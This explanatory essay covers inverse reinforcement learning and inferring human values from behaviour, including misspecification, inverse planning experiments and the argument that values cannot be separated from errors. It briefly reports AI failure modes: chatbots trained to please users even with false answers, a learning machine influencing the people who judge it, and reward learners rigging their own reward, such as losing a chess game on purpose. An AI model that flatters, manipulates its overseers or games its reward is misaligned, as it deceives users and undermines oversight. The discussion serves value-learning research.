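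His proposal for chatbots is still a version of the second principle. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview from November, he says that training has taught chatbots to please their users, even with false answers. He wants them never to be fully certain of their goal and, where they lack knowledge, to put humanity's interests before the individual user's. A chatbot would then need some way to weigh one user's preferences against everyone else's, and Russell says this part of the theory is unfinished.

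## Engineering assumptions that do not hold for human values

Engineers who used IRL on robots and cars could set up the problem to suit the method. Their seven most important assumptions all become doubtful when the reward is supposed to represent what a person values.

| Assumption | How engineers secured it | When the target is a person's values |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen in advance | They listed 15 for the highway and 25 for LittleDog | Nobody has a complete list |
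| Known dynamics | They wrote a simulator, or fitted a model to a few minutes of flying | People act in a society that nobody can simulate, on beliefs that nobody records |
| A bounded task | They set the terrain, the destination or the manoeuvre | Values also determine which tasks are worth doing |
| A competent demonstrator | They used an expert pilot and kept his best attempts | Everyone makes mistakes, often systematic ones |
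| Stable preferences | They recorded short demonstrations and fitted the reward before the robot acted on it | Preferences change over a lifetime, and the machine may change them |
| A machine with roughly the demonstrator's options | The computer used the same helicopter and controls as the pilot | A capable machine could do things that no person has ever been able to do |
| A designer who can test policies and discard bad ones | They used simulators and a safety pilot, and picked policies by eye | Some faults appear too late, or where the designer can't see them |

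### What the features leave out

If the "true" reward in driving is personal happiness, as Abbeel and Ng suggested, their 15 features could stand in for it on a simulated highway only because little else in the driver's life was at stake there. Their error bound allows a loss proportional to the part of the reward that the features miss. With γ = 0.99, a missing part of 0.5 per step allows a loss as large as the entire possible total, so the bound guarantees nothing.

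They point out that a rich enough list of features removes the restriction. With a separate feature for every state and action, the weights can express any reward. But a demonstration in one state then gives no information about the reward in any other. They leave the automatic construction of features as an open problem.

An incomplete feature list also distorts the weights of the features on it, because the algorithm has to explain the behaviour using only those features. Suppose a driver can get to work by a 5-kilometre road or an 8-kilometre one, and takes the longer road on 90% of mornings because it passes their child's school. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the longer road's reward must be higher by log 9, or 2.20. If length is the only feature, the algorithm infers that the driver likes long roads, with a reward of 0.73 per extra kilometre. The driver's real rewards might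 be −1 per kilometre and 5.20 for passing the school, which would produce the same choices.

A machine that uses the inferred reward to plan other trips will always choose the longer road, and it will drive in circles if nothing limits its route. Watching a thousand more mornings would only make the observer more certain of the value 0.73.

The observer's mistake is called misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the person or the world and the real one. It differs from reward ambiguity. Adding a feature for the school corrects the model but makes the answer ambiguous, because the commute shows only that three times the length weight plus the school weight equals 2.20. Watching the driver during the school holidays could resolve the ambiguity. Without the school feature, the holiday trips would just look inconsistent with the others.

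### Wrong about options, information or plans

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans, who considered IRL a promising route to safe AI, collected other ways in which a wrong model of a person leads to wrong inferences about their values. An observer can misjudge what a person can do, knows, or is planning. If someone walks to a café that has closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an observer who doesn't allow for forgetting might infer that they intend to keep resetting them.

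Even identifying a person's actions can require assumptions about their values. A car can record a driver's steering and braking, but a film of two pilots shows only part of what they do. If an attacker hits one pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, someone has to decide whether hitting back is evidence of the pilot's values. An IRL algorithm can't learn the answer, because it never observes the mental processes that connect his values to his behaviour.

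Long-term plans make rewards hard to infer even when the actions are clear. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal could score lower if it contains small errors about how the task leads to the goal. Choosing the model that predicts best may therefore select the wrong reward, and the mistake would show only when a shortcut to the goal appeared. The available data make this worse, because internet companies have many short records of many people, and their longer records mostly cover online activity. They might show a student reading course notes every night, but not the exam or the job that followed.

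Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. After six days, a model that assumed noisy but otherwise optimal choices assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she wrote it, the estimate returned almost to its starting value, because the model now treated her choices on all nine days as noise. A second model, which allowed for people giving extra weight to immediate costs, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

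*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) focuses on the errors a robot makes about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that wrongly assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

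Such errors can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a commuter without a car can choose between bus journeys of 60 and 70 minutes and takes the shorter one. A robot uses β = 1 and considers it equally likely that the commuter values ten minutes of travel at −1 or at +1.

| Journeys the robot thinks were available | What the robot infers |
|---|---|
| 60 and 70 minutes (correct) | 2.7 to 1 that the commuter dislikes travelling |
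| 20, 30, 60 and 70 minutes | 20 to 1 that the commuter likes travelling |
| 20, 30 and 60 minutes | 71 to 1 that the commuter likes travelling |

The last row is the worst case that Freedman and colleagues identify. The robot assumes the person had better options that were not really available and omits the worse one that the person rejected, so the person's choice looks like the worst available. In simulated grids with patches of lava, the researchers measured how much reward a robot lost compared with one given the person's real options. The average loss was 2.06 for errors of this type, but 0.23 when the robot assumed better options and also included all the real ones. When the best option was available to the person and the robot included it, the average loss was close to zero.

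The paper also proves that some errors cancel. If the person would choose the same thing from either set of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse, the expected loss is zero. It recommends assuming a large set of options, which makes the worst case less likely. In the commuter example, this reduces the odds from 71 to 20, but the robot is still wrong. The experiments drew most of the option sets at random, so they don't show how often people's real limitations produce the bad cases.

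### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats the more general problem in which a person's true reward produces behaviour by one rule and the observer assumes another. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule. The strictest standard requires this reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. A weaker standard requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies.

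| What the observer gets wrong | What survives |
|---|---|
| The rationality parameter β, if its true value is the same in every state | The ranking of all policies |
| The form of the noise, if the observer assumes Boltzmann choices and the person's most frequent action in every state is the best one | The best policies, but not always the rest of the ranking |
| Anything about how the person chooses, if the observer assumes perfect choices | Neither, in general |
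| The discount factor | Neither, in general |
| The transition probabilities | Neither, in general |

The second row covers a driver who chooses less reliably when tired, as long as the driver still takes the better road more often. The observer would misjudge how much the roads differ but would still recommend the right one. The second row doesn't cover Bob, a smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's post who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. If Bob doesn't value smoking, his most frequent action is not the best one, and watching him in more situations wouldn't correct the inference that he does.

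A nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward, though Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that it would and left the question for later work. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. It proves that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 on the resulting error can hold for every reward. The same is true if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong.

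Reward shaping explains why. The two-state agent moves from A to B and stays there, and its true reward is 1 per step in B and 0 in A. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90, but the agent's is 0.91. Shaping the true reward with the assumed factor and a potential of 1,000 for B gives a reward of 900 for moving to B, −99 for each step staying there and −999 for leaving.

| Plan | Value at 0.90 | Value at 0.91 |
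|---|---|---|
| From A, stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| From A, go to B and stay | 9 | −101 |
| From B, stay in B | −990 | −1,100 |
| From B, go to A and stay | −999 | −999 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, the shaping cancels, and the shaped reward explains the agent's behaviour as well as the true reward does. With 0.91, a small part of the shaping remains, and multiplying it by a potential of 1,000 makes it large enough to reverse the best plan in both states.

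This is a worst case, and a learner that penalizes large rewards would not choose a potential of 1,000. The theorem establishes what an observer can guarantee but doesn't estimate how often IRL goes wrong. Still, knowing people's discount rates to the required precision is unrealistic, since published estimates vary widely.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable with a finite number of demonstrations. Two opposite rewards can produce almost the same behaviour if the choice matters little to the person under both. For example, someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time is hard to distinguish from someone who picks it 49.9% of the time. Here the measured error in the inferred reward is large, but acting on the wrong reward does the person little harm.

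*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that a wrong noise level only rescales the reward. It also proves that if a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to other environments about as well as the expert's behaviour allows. The driver with a child at school doesn't meet that condition, because the only weight on route length that explains the commute has the wrong sign.

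*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning which of several options is best. Errors from assuming the wrong prior were largest at the start and generally shrank with more observations. Assuming the wrong formula for the learner's choice probabilities also produced an error, and the observer may get no warning of this mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward inferred under a wrong model of behaviour is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

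### Machines that act while they learn

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm estimated the driver's feature totals from a finished recording, so the learned policy could not alter the evidence. A machine that serves someone for years would learn while acting, so its actions could affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child will earn a reward of 10 for being a banker if that is the goal, or 1 for being a doctor if that is the goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and asking the mother leads to the higher reward.

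They call such a learning process riggable. In an unriggable one, the learner's actions can't change which reward it ends up with on average. That condition rules out the household robot's leading question about tea, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins. The chance that its reward favours white is one half whether or not it swaps. It will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

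Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, under which the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the machine can't influence. The pilot's intended path was such a fact because it was fixed in old recordings, but years of living with the machine might influence a person's future preferences.

The machine's abilities also determine how much damage an error can do. Robotics researchers usually work with a machine that can do less than the demonstrator. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't copy an expert everywhere because their bodies or senses differ from the expert's. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and it has to interact with the environment to find out which are serious.

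A machine with more options than people has the reverse problem, because no demonstration shows a person accepting or rejecting the extra ones. The commuting driver could only choose between 5 and 8 kilometres. A machine that acted on the same inferred reward while planning a city's roads could make every journey longer.

### Losing the acceptance test

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied nasty driving as readily as nice driving, so the designer had to reject bad policies. Armstrong and colleagues describe much the same process for hand-written rewards, in which a user watches the agent exploit a flaw and then refines the reward.

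This routine works only if the test reveals the flaw. The reward of 0.73 per kilometre reproduces the driver's commute exactly, so it would pass a test on that commute. Users of a navigation app would soon complain about its routes for other journeys. But if a machine set health policy from inferred values, the effects of an error might take decades to appear, and the designers might not be able to reverse them. A machine that is still learning can also gain by influencing the people who judge it, because their feedback determines its reward.

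Designers could instead inspect the learned reward itself, which Skalse and Abate recommend doing carefully before using it. They would notice a positive weight on road length, but a neural network with millions of parameters has no single weight like this to check.

### Broad priors, caution and learned features

One reply, which Russell suggested in 2015, is to consider many more possible rewards. For the driver, allowing for unknown attractions on particular roads would help, but a wider range of length weights would not. If such an attraction and a liking for length are equally plausible in advance, the observer might divide the 2.20 equally between them. The inferred liking for length would then fall to 0.37 per kilometre. This still has the wrong sign, but trips elsewhere could correct it further.

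However, a broad prior readmits rewards that fit the behaviour in one setting and fail in another, like the one with a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward remains among them. An observer may need to narrow the set to find the true reward, but risks excluding it by narrowing too far.

Another reply is that the machine should act cautiously when it might be wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot fall back on a safe policy whenever it sees a person do something its model treated as impossible. This would help with errors that conflict with the data. But misspecification often leads to high confidence in a wrong conclusion, as with Alice's paper and the commuter's bus ride. Machines would then need to be cautious even when their models assign high confidence to a conclusion,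 for example by staying close to what people already do. That would rule out many of the new plans that make a capable machine useful.

Researchers have also made progress on finding the features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the fact that demonstrations vary little in features the demonstrator consistently controls and widely in features the demonstrator neglects. The robot names the neglected features in plain language and asks for new demonstrations, which improved the recovered reward more than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) targets questions about preferences in a similar way, using features that engineers write, an algorithm learns or a language model suggests from a description of the task. A language model might well suggest a school as a reason for a detour. But the method still assumes a set of candidate features, so its questions can't cover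 a feature that no engineer, algorithm or language model has proposed. Soares's worry also applies to learned features, whose meaning may shift when the machine revises its model of the world.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls reward inference "highly brittle" to misspecification and proposes a method that assumes no model of behaviour. A program would learn the connection between behaviour and reward from tasks where researchers already know the reward or can label it. Someone can supply those labels for parking or fetching objects, but nobody can label a person's values as a whole, so the program would have to extend what it learned from small tasks to decisions unlike any it had trained on.

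## Inverse planning: modelling people who make mistakes

Inverse planning is a theory in cognitive science that people infer each other's goals and beliefs by assuming that others plan more or less rationally. Its mathematics is nearly the same as that of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Models usually use an MDP and the Boltzmann formula, with a set of possible goals instead of reward functions. IRL algorithms aim to find the demonstrator's reward, or at least to perform as well as the demonstrator, whereas inverse planning models aim to predict what human observers will conclude, even when those observers are wrong.

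*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down the street when she suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may be hurrying to her next errand after posting a letter. People think of such explanations easily, and simple versions of this skill appear early. Experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others suggest that infants of 6 to 12 months expect even moving shapes to take efficient routes to their goals.

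Baker and colleagues described a Bayesian model of this skill in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). The 2009 paper tested several versions of the model against detailed human judgements.

### Goals in a maze

Sixteen people watched a small circle move through a grid with three marked goals, A, B and C. The experimenters told them the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some displays it had a gap. When the animation paused along the route, the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

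The gap matters because it gives the alien a second route. Suppose A is 12 steps away around the wall and 13 through the gap, while B is 13 steps away around the wall and only 10 through the gap. If each step costs 1 and β = 1, an alien heading for A goes around with probability 0.73, but one heading for B does so with probability 0.05. An observer who initially thought A and B equally likely, and then saw the alien go around, should think A about 15 times as likely as B. If the wall has no gap, the alien has to go around it to reach either goal, so going around is not evidence for either one. The viewers' ratings followed this pattern, though less sharply. In typical displays where the alien had avoided a gap, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

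Baker and colleagues compared four models, three of which correspond to the explanations of the woman in the street. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point. In a third, they saw up to four complete paths and predicted the alien's route from a new starting place. The table gives each model's average correlation with people's judgements on displays that were not used to fit the model.

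| Model | Goal during the movement | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal, with noise | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the last move pointed towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a simple rule that uses only the latest steps of the path. It did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because most displays had an obvious interpretation. It failed when those steps could lead to either A or B and only the earlier choice at the gap distinguished between the two.

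The third experiment separates the models more clearly. If an alien repeatedly detours through the same square from different starting places, people infer that it wants to visit that square and expect it to go there again. The model with changing goals is flexible enough to explain each detour as a change of mind, but it predicts future behaviour poorly because it assumes that more arbitrary changes will follow.

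In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal matched people best at β = 0.5, and the model with changing goals at β = 2. The simpler model could only treat a change of direction as error, so it needed a higher noise level (a lower β) to fit the same behaviour. An IRL algorithm with a missing feature likewise treats as error the behaviour that the feature would explain.

### Wanting a truck that isn't there

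The maze models assume that the alien knows where everything is. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed this assumption, developing an approach from *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011).

In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. He walks past it and around a building, where he sees a Lebanese truck in a second parking spot. He then goes back to the Korean truck. Observers conclude that he most wanted a Mexican truck, which never appears in the scene, and that he had expected to find it behind the building. They also conclude that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

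The model describes the student as a planner with incomplete information, using a partially observable MDP. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and chooses actions that suit his desires given those beliefs. For a single action, the observer's inference is

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝
P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

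The observer infers beliefs and desires together because each affects the interpretation of the other. If the student had known that the Lebanese truck was behind the building, his walk would have been a waste of effort, so an observer who assumes he knew has to treat the walk as a mistake.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes. In the second, 176 people saw someone search for food and had to infer where three hidden carts were.

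| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent already knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direct cues from motion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues predicted people's judgments about beliefs about as well as the full model did. But Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights for the cues in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, whereas the full model used the same principles in both. The results are good evidence that people consider beliefs, desires and effort together, at least in scenes like these.

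This kind of model could also avoid the mistake in Soares's example of the operator whose friend is in danger, because it infers what the operator believes. However, the food-truck model lists every possible arrangement of the trucks, and nobody could list everything an operator might believe about the world.

### Passing a tempting shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) brought this approach into research on how AI systems could learn what people value. Evans and Goodman had earlier worked with Baker and Tenenbaum on *Help or Hinder* (2009), which models how observers infer that one agent is helping or hindering another. The Future of Life Institute supported the 2015 work.

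Evans and colleagues wanted the machine to infer a person's false beliefs and weaknesses along with their preferences. The weakness they modelled is time inconsistency, which means making a plan and later abandoning it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d has its value multiplied by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures how strongly the person discounts the future. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, and the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, the preference reverses. Ordinary discounting by γ per day never causes a reversal, because only the one-day difference between the payments affects the comparison.

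The formula doesn't determine what the person does, because that also depends on whether they foresee the reversal. A naive planner assumes that their future self will keep to today's ranking, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts what their future self will choose. In the model, the value of taking action a in state s, when the planner imagines it at delay d, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

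The two planners differ only in how they predict the next action a′. The naive planner assumes that the future self will discount as if from today, with delay d + 1. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, because the future self will experience that moment as the present. Both choose their actual actions with d = 0 and some Boltzmann noise.

In Evans and colleagues' example, someone looking for a meal can go to a vegetarian café or to either of two identical doughnut shops. We add some numbers and leave out the noise. Doughnuts are worth 8, the café is worth 18, and k = 1 per step. The café is 6 steps away. One doughnut shop is 3 steps away in another direction, and the second is 4 steps away on the direct route to the café.

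| Position on the direct route | Second doughnut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.60 | 2.57 |
| 1 step from the shop | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| At the shop door | 8.00 | 6.00 |

From the start, the first doughnut shop is worth 8/4 = 2.00, less than the café, so the naive planner sets out for the café. The café remains the better option until the planner reaches the door of the second doughnut shop, where the doughnuts become worth more and the planner stops. The planner has by then walked past a closer shop selling the same doughnuts. Someone who wanted doughnuts all along, or who was determined to reach the café, would not do this.

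The sophisticated planner foresees this and rules out the direct route. If another route reaches the café in 7 steps without passing the shop, it is worth 18/8 = 2.25, and the planner takes it. If that route needs 9 steps, it is worth only 1.80, and the planner goes straight to the first doughnut shop. Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) explains that a sophisticated agent still favours its present self, even though it correctly predicts how its present behaviour will affect later costs.

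An observer who knows that doughnuts are worth 8 and sees the naive planner's path can reverse this reasoning. The café must be worth more than 14, or the planner would have gone to the closer doughnut shop, but less than 24, or the planner would have resisted the doughnuts at the door. An observer who doesn't allow for temptation can only attribute the path to noise or assume something else, such as a preference for the second shop or ignorance of the first.

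### Comparing the inferences with people's

Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same paths. In one experiment, 120 people first saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations for one of the two paths. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for the naive path and avoiding temptation for the sophisticated one.

In another experiment, people had no information about earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. The doughnut shops could now differ, and a noodle shop on the longer route was closed. Participants cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, someone who took the longer route might have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each path. The model ranked temptation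 lower because temptation fits the path only when the values fall within a narrow range, such as 14 to 24 in our example.

In a final experiment, 50 people saw three trips by the same person, who ate at a doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, and 54% of the participants thought the person preferred it. Counting choices would have led to the conclusion that the person preferred the doughnut shop.

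The similarity of these two numbers is weak evidence for the model. The 54% is 27 people out of 50, which is too close to an even split to show that most people favour the café. It also measures how many people gave an answer, while the 0.59 is a single observer's confidence. The first two experiments support the model better because they show that people readily use temptation and ignorance to explain behaviour.

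### People who cannot plan everything in advance

People make some mistakes because planning is difficult. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that wants a gem behind locked doors. The agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, then finds that it should have collected two other keys first. Its plan has permanently failed, but a human observer can still see which gem it wanted. Even 18-month-old infants will help an adult whose plan has failed in this way.

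A model with Boltzmann noise in each action handles planning failures badly. Suppose someone walks ten steps in the wrong direction because they overlooked a locked door. If the model assigns each wrong step a probability of 0.3 under the true goal, the whole walk has a probability of about 6 in a million, and the model will probably infer a different goal. But the person's only mistake was to stop planning too early. If that mistake has a probability of 0.2 and the person then follows the plan faithfully, the whole walk also has a probability of 0.2.

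Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model an agent with a limited budget for planning:

1. The agent draws a random budget, which is the number of possible future states it will examine. Medium budgets are the most likely.
2. It searches for a plan with a noisy version of the route-finding algorithm A*. It tends to examine states for which the cost so far plus the estimated remaining distance to the goal is low.
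3. When the budget runs out, it follows the partial plan to the last state it selected.
4. If it reaches the end of the plan, or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again.

The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a collection of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After every observed move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and it extends a guessed plan only when the agent reaches the end of that plan or departs from it. It drops unlikely guesses, but can bring a goal back if the agent later moves towards it. The algorithm needs much less computation than most IRL methods, which have to solve the whole MDP for every possible goal.

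Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the method inferred goals more accurately than a Bayesian IRL method, often with orders of magnitude less computation. Here, the inferred goal can be checked against the gem the agent was actually after. The observer still needs a list of possible goals, an exact description of the doors and keys, and a correct account of how the agent searches.

### Adding language

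People also reveal their goals by talking. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate how likely a person with a given plan would be to give a particular instruction. Bayesian inference then combines that estimate with evidence from the person's movements. If someone says "get me that key" while walking towards a red door, the words don't specify which key, but their direction suggests which one they mean.

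A language model that can propose candidate features could probably suggest biases too. It might well suggest temptation to explain why someone walked past one doughnut shop and into another. An engineer would still have to turn "temptation" into a formula that predicts behaviour, as Evans and colleagues did with hyperbolic discounting. The suggestions would come largely from what people have written about each other's behaviour, so they may leave out errors that people don't notice.

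### The list of errors and the standard of success

In all of these models, researchers have to specify each kind of error and its effect on behaviour before the observer can infer it. Evans and colleagues included false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, but not forgetting or social pressure. If someone avoids a doughnut shop because a former partner works there, the model might infer that the person finds doughnuts hard to resist. Researchers could add this kind of avoidance to the model, but nobody has a complete list of the ways people go wrong. Some researchers have instead tried to learn the errors from data, which raises the question of whether behaviour alone can distinguish an error from a preference.

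Considering more kinds of error also makes the inferred preferences less certain, just as considering more features does. Temptation, ignorance and a liking for long walks can all explain the same route, so a machine has to decide where to take the person for lunch without knowing which explanation is right.

The list also contains judgements about what counts as an error. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as the person's real preferences, so someone who eats the doughnuts has given in to temptation. Many people would agree with this about smoking, but someone who skips an evening of work to see a friend may think the original plan was the mistake. The discounting formula describes both cases equally well, so it cannot determine whether a machine should help the person keep to the original plan or act on the later preference.

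Finally, most of the evidence for these models is that their inferences agree with people's. Agreement is the right test for a theory of how people understand each other, and it is useful for a robot that has to anticipate what an onlooker will think, but it doesn't show that the inferred goals are correct. The circle in the maze had no mind, so the experimenters could compare the model's inferences with the viewers' but had no true goal to check either against. The experimenters in the food-truck study also left out five of the 78 scenes they had created because the behaviour did not fit a rational agent.

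Baker and colleagues point out that observers may be accurate when someone is walking towards food, because people probably do plan short walks efficiently, but that observers may assume too much rationality in other situations. For example, an onlooker might think a colleague chose a poor pension after careful thought, when the colleague never opened the form. A machine that matched the onlooker perfectly would make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues' priorities for further work include finding a standard other than human judgement.

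## Can values be separated from errors?

Evans and colleagues' model could infer that someone preferred the café because the researchers had already classed stopping for doughnuts as giving in to temptation. An observer without a list of errors has to infer two things from the same behaviour. One is the person's reward function, R. The other is their planner, p, which turns the reward into actions and contains all their skill, haste, ignorance and bias. Together they produce the policy:

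p(R) = π

The observer sees only the policy π. Recovering the reward R from it is like finding two numbers when given only their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if an observer assumes nothing about the planner p, the reward R could be anything. A perfectly rational agent's behaviour also fits many rewards, but an observer can remove much of that ambiguity by watching the agent in different environments. If the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, watching it in more environments may not help.

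### A chess player who loses

Suppose a chess player, Nora, looks only one move ahead. She takes any piece she can without checking whether her opponent can recapture. She beats beginners and loses to everyone else. An observer wants to know whether she is trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose.

In one game she lost, a player had three moves, with winning chances of 90%, 50% and 10%, and she chose the last. A rational player who wanted to lose would do the same. So would a perfectly anti-rational player who wanted to win, because she would always pick the move that served her aims worst. So would a player who ignored her aims and always made that move in that position. The first two explanations lead to the same move in every situation, because maximising a reward R is the same as minimising −R.

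Her wins against beginners rule out the explanation that she is rational and always wants to lose. But each explanation below predicts every move she makes in every game.

| What she wants | How she plans | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks one move ahead and picks the move that seems best for her aim | Warn her when her opponent can take back |
| To lose | Looks one move ahead and picks the move that seems worst for her aim | Help her lose |
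| To make exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | Leave her play as it is |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | Get her to play anything else |
| Nothing | Makes those moves whatever she wants | Anything, since every outcome scores zero |

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

The argument has six steps:

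1. The observer knows the person's complete policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise, and also knows the environment. No real observer knows this much, so a lack of data can't explain the failure.
2. Every reward fits the policy. For any R, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores R and simply outputs the policy.
3. The observer might therefore prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward.
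4. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy in one short step, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also turn the policy into any of the last three rows of the table, so those pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.
5. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Every reasonable pair therefore has an opposite that is about equally simple.
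6. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the simplest ones.

The second step already limits what a machine can safely do. Suppose it must turn left or right for someone, and one direction is worth 1 to them and the other −1. The wrong choice leaves them 2 worse off than the correct one. Tossing a coin gives an average loss of 1, and a machine with no information about R can't guarantee a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this kind by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the machine does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

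The proofs of the fourth and fifth steps are short, but they depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair takes a single character and every other pair takes thousands. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language without such tricks, in which a minus sign or a simple search for the largest number takes little code. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. They argue that the problem remains even if the measure counts a program's running time. Limiting only the reward's complexity would favour the explanation that the player wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's would favour the explanation that she wants to make exactly the moves she makes.

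The last step is a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person would have to include the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs need no such details, since each implies that the person either never makes a mistake or makes one with every action. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple formula.

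These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the person's real aims and flaws might still be the shortest program that generates it. That is true of Nora, because "look one move ahead and try to win" is much shorter than a list of her moves, and the absurd pairs would have to contain that rule or something equivalent. For her, Occam's razor might well eliminate the last three rows of the table.

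It would still not distinguish the first row from the second. That result does not depend on the conjecture, and it is the more worrying one in practice, because a machine that picked the second row would try to make Nora lose.

### Why better prediction is not enough

Christiano had described a related difficulty two years earlier. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), he imagined giving a machine unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asking it to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy" problem because it removes the usual limits on data and computation, but he considered it wide open.

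With such a table for Nora, a machine could play exactly as she does and lose the games she loses. To play better on her behalf, it has to know which of her habits to correct. Suppose she takes a pawn and loses her queen in one game and, in another, offers a draw while winning because her opponent feels ill. Each choice keeps her from winning. Most people would call the lost queen a mistake and the draw an act of kindness, but the table doesn't show that difference. Predicting her more accurately can't help, because the table already predicts her perfectly.

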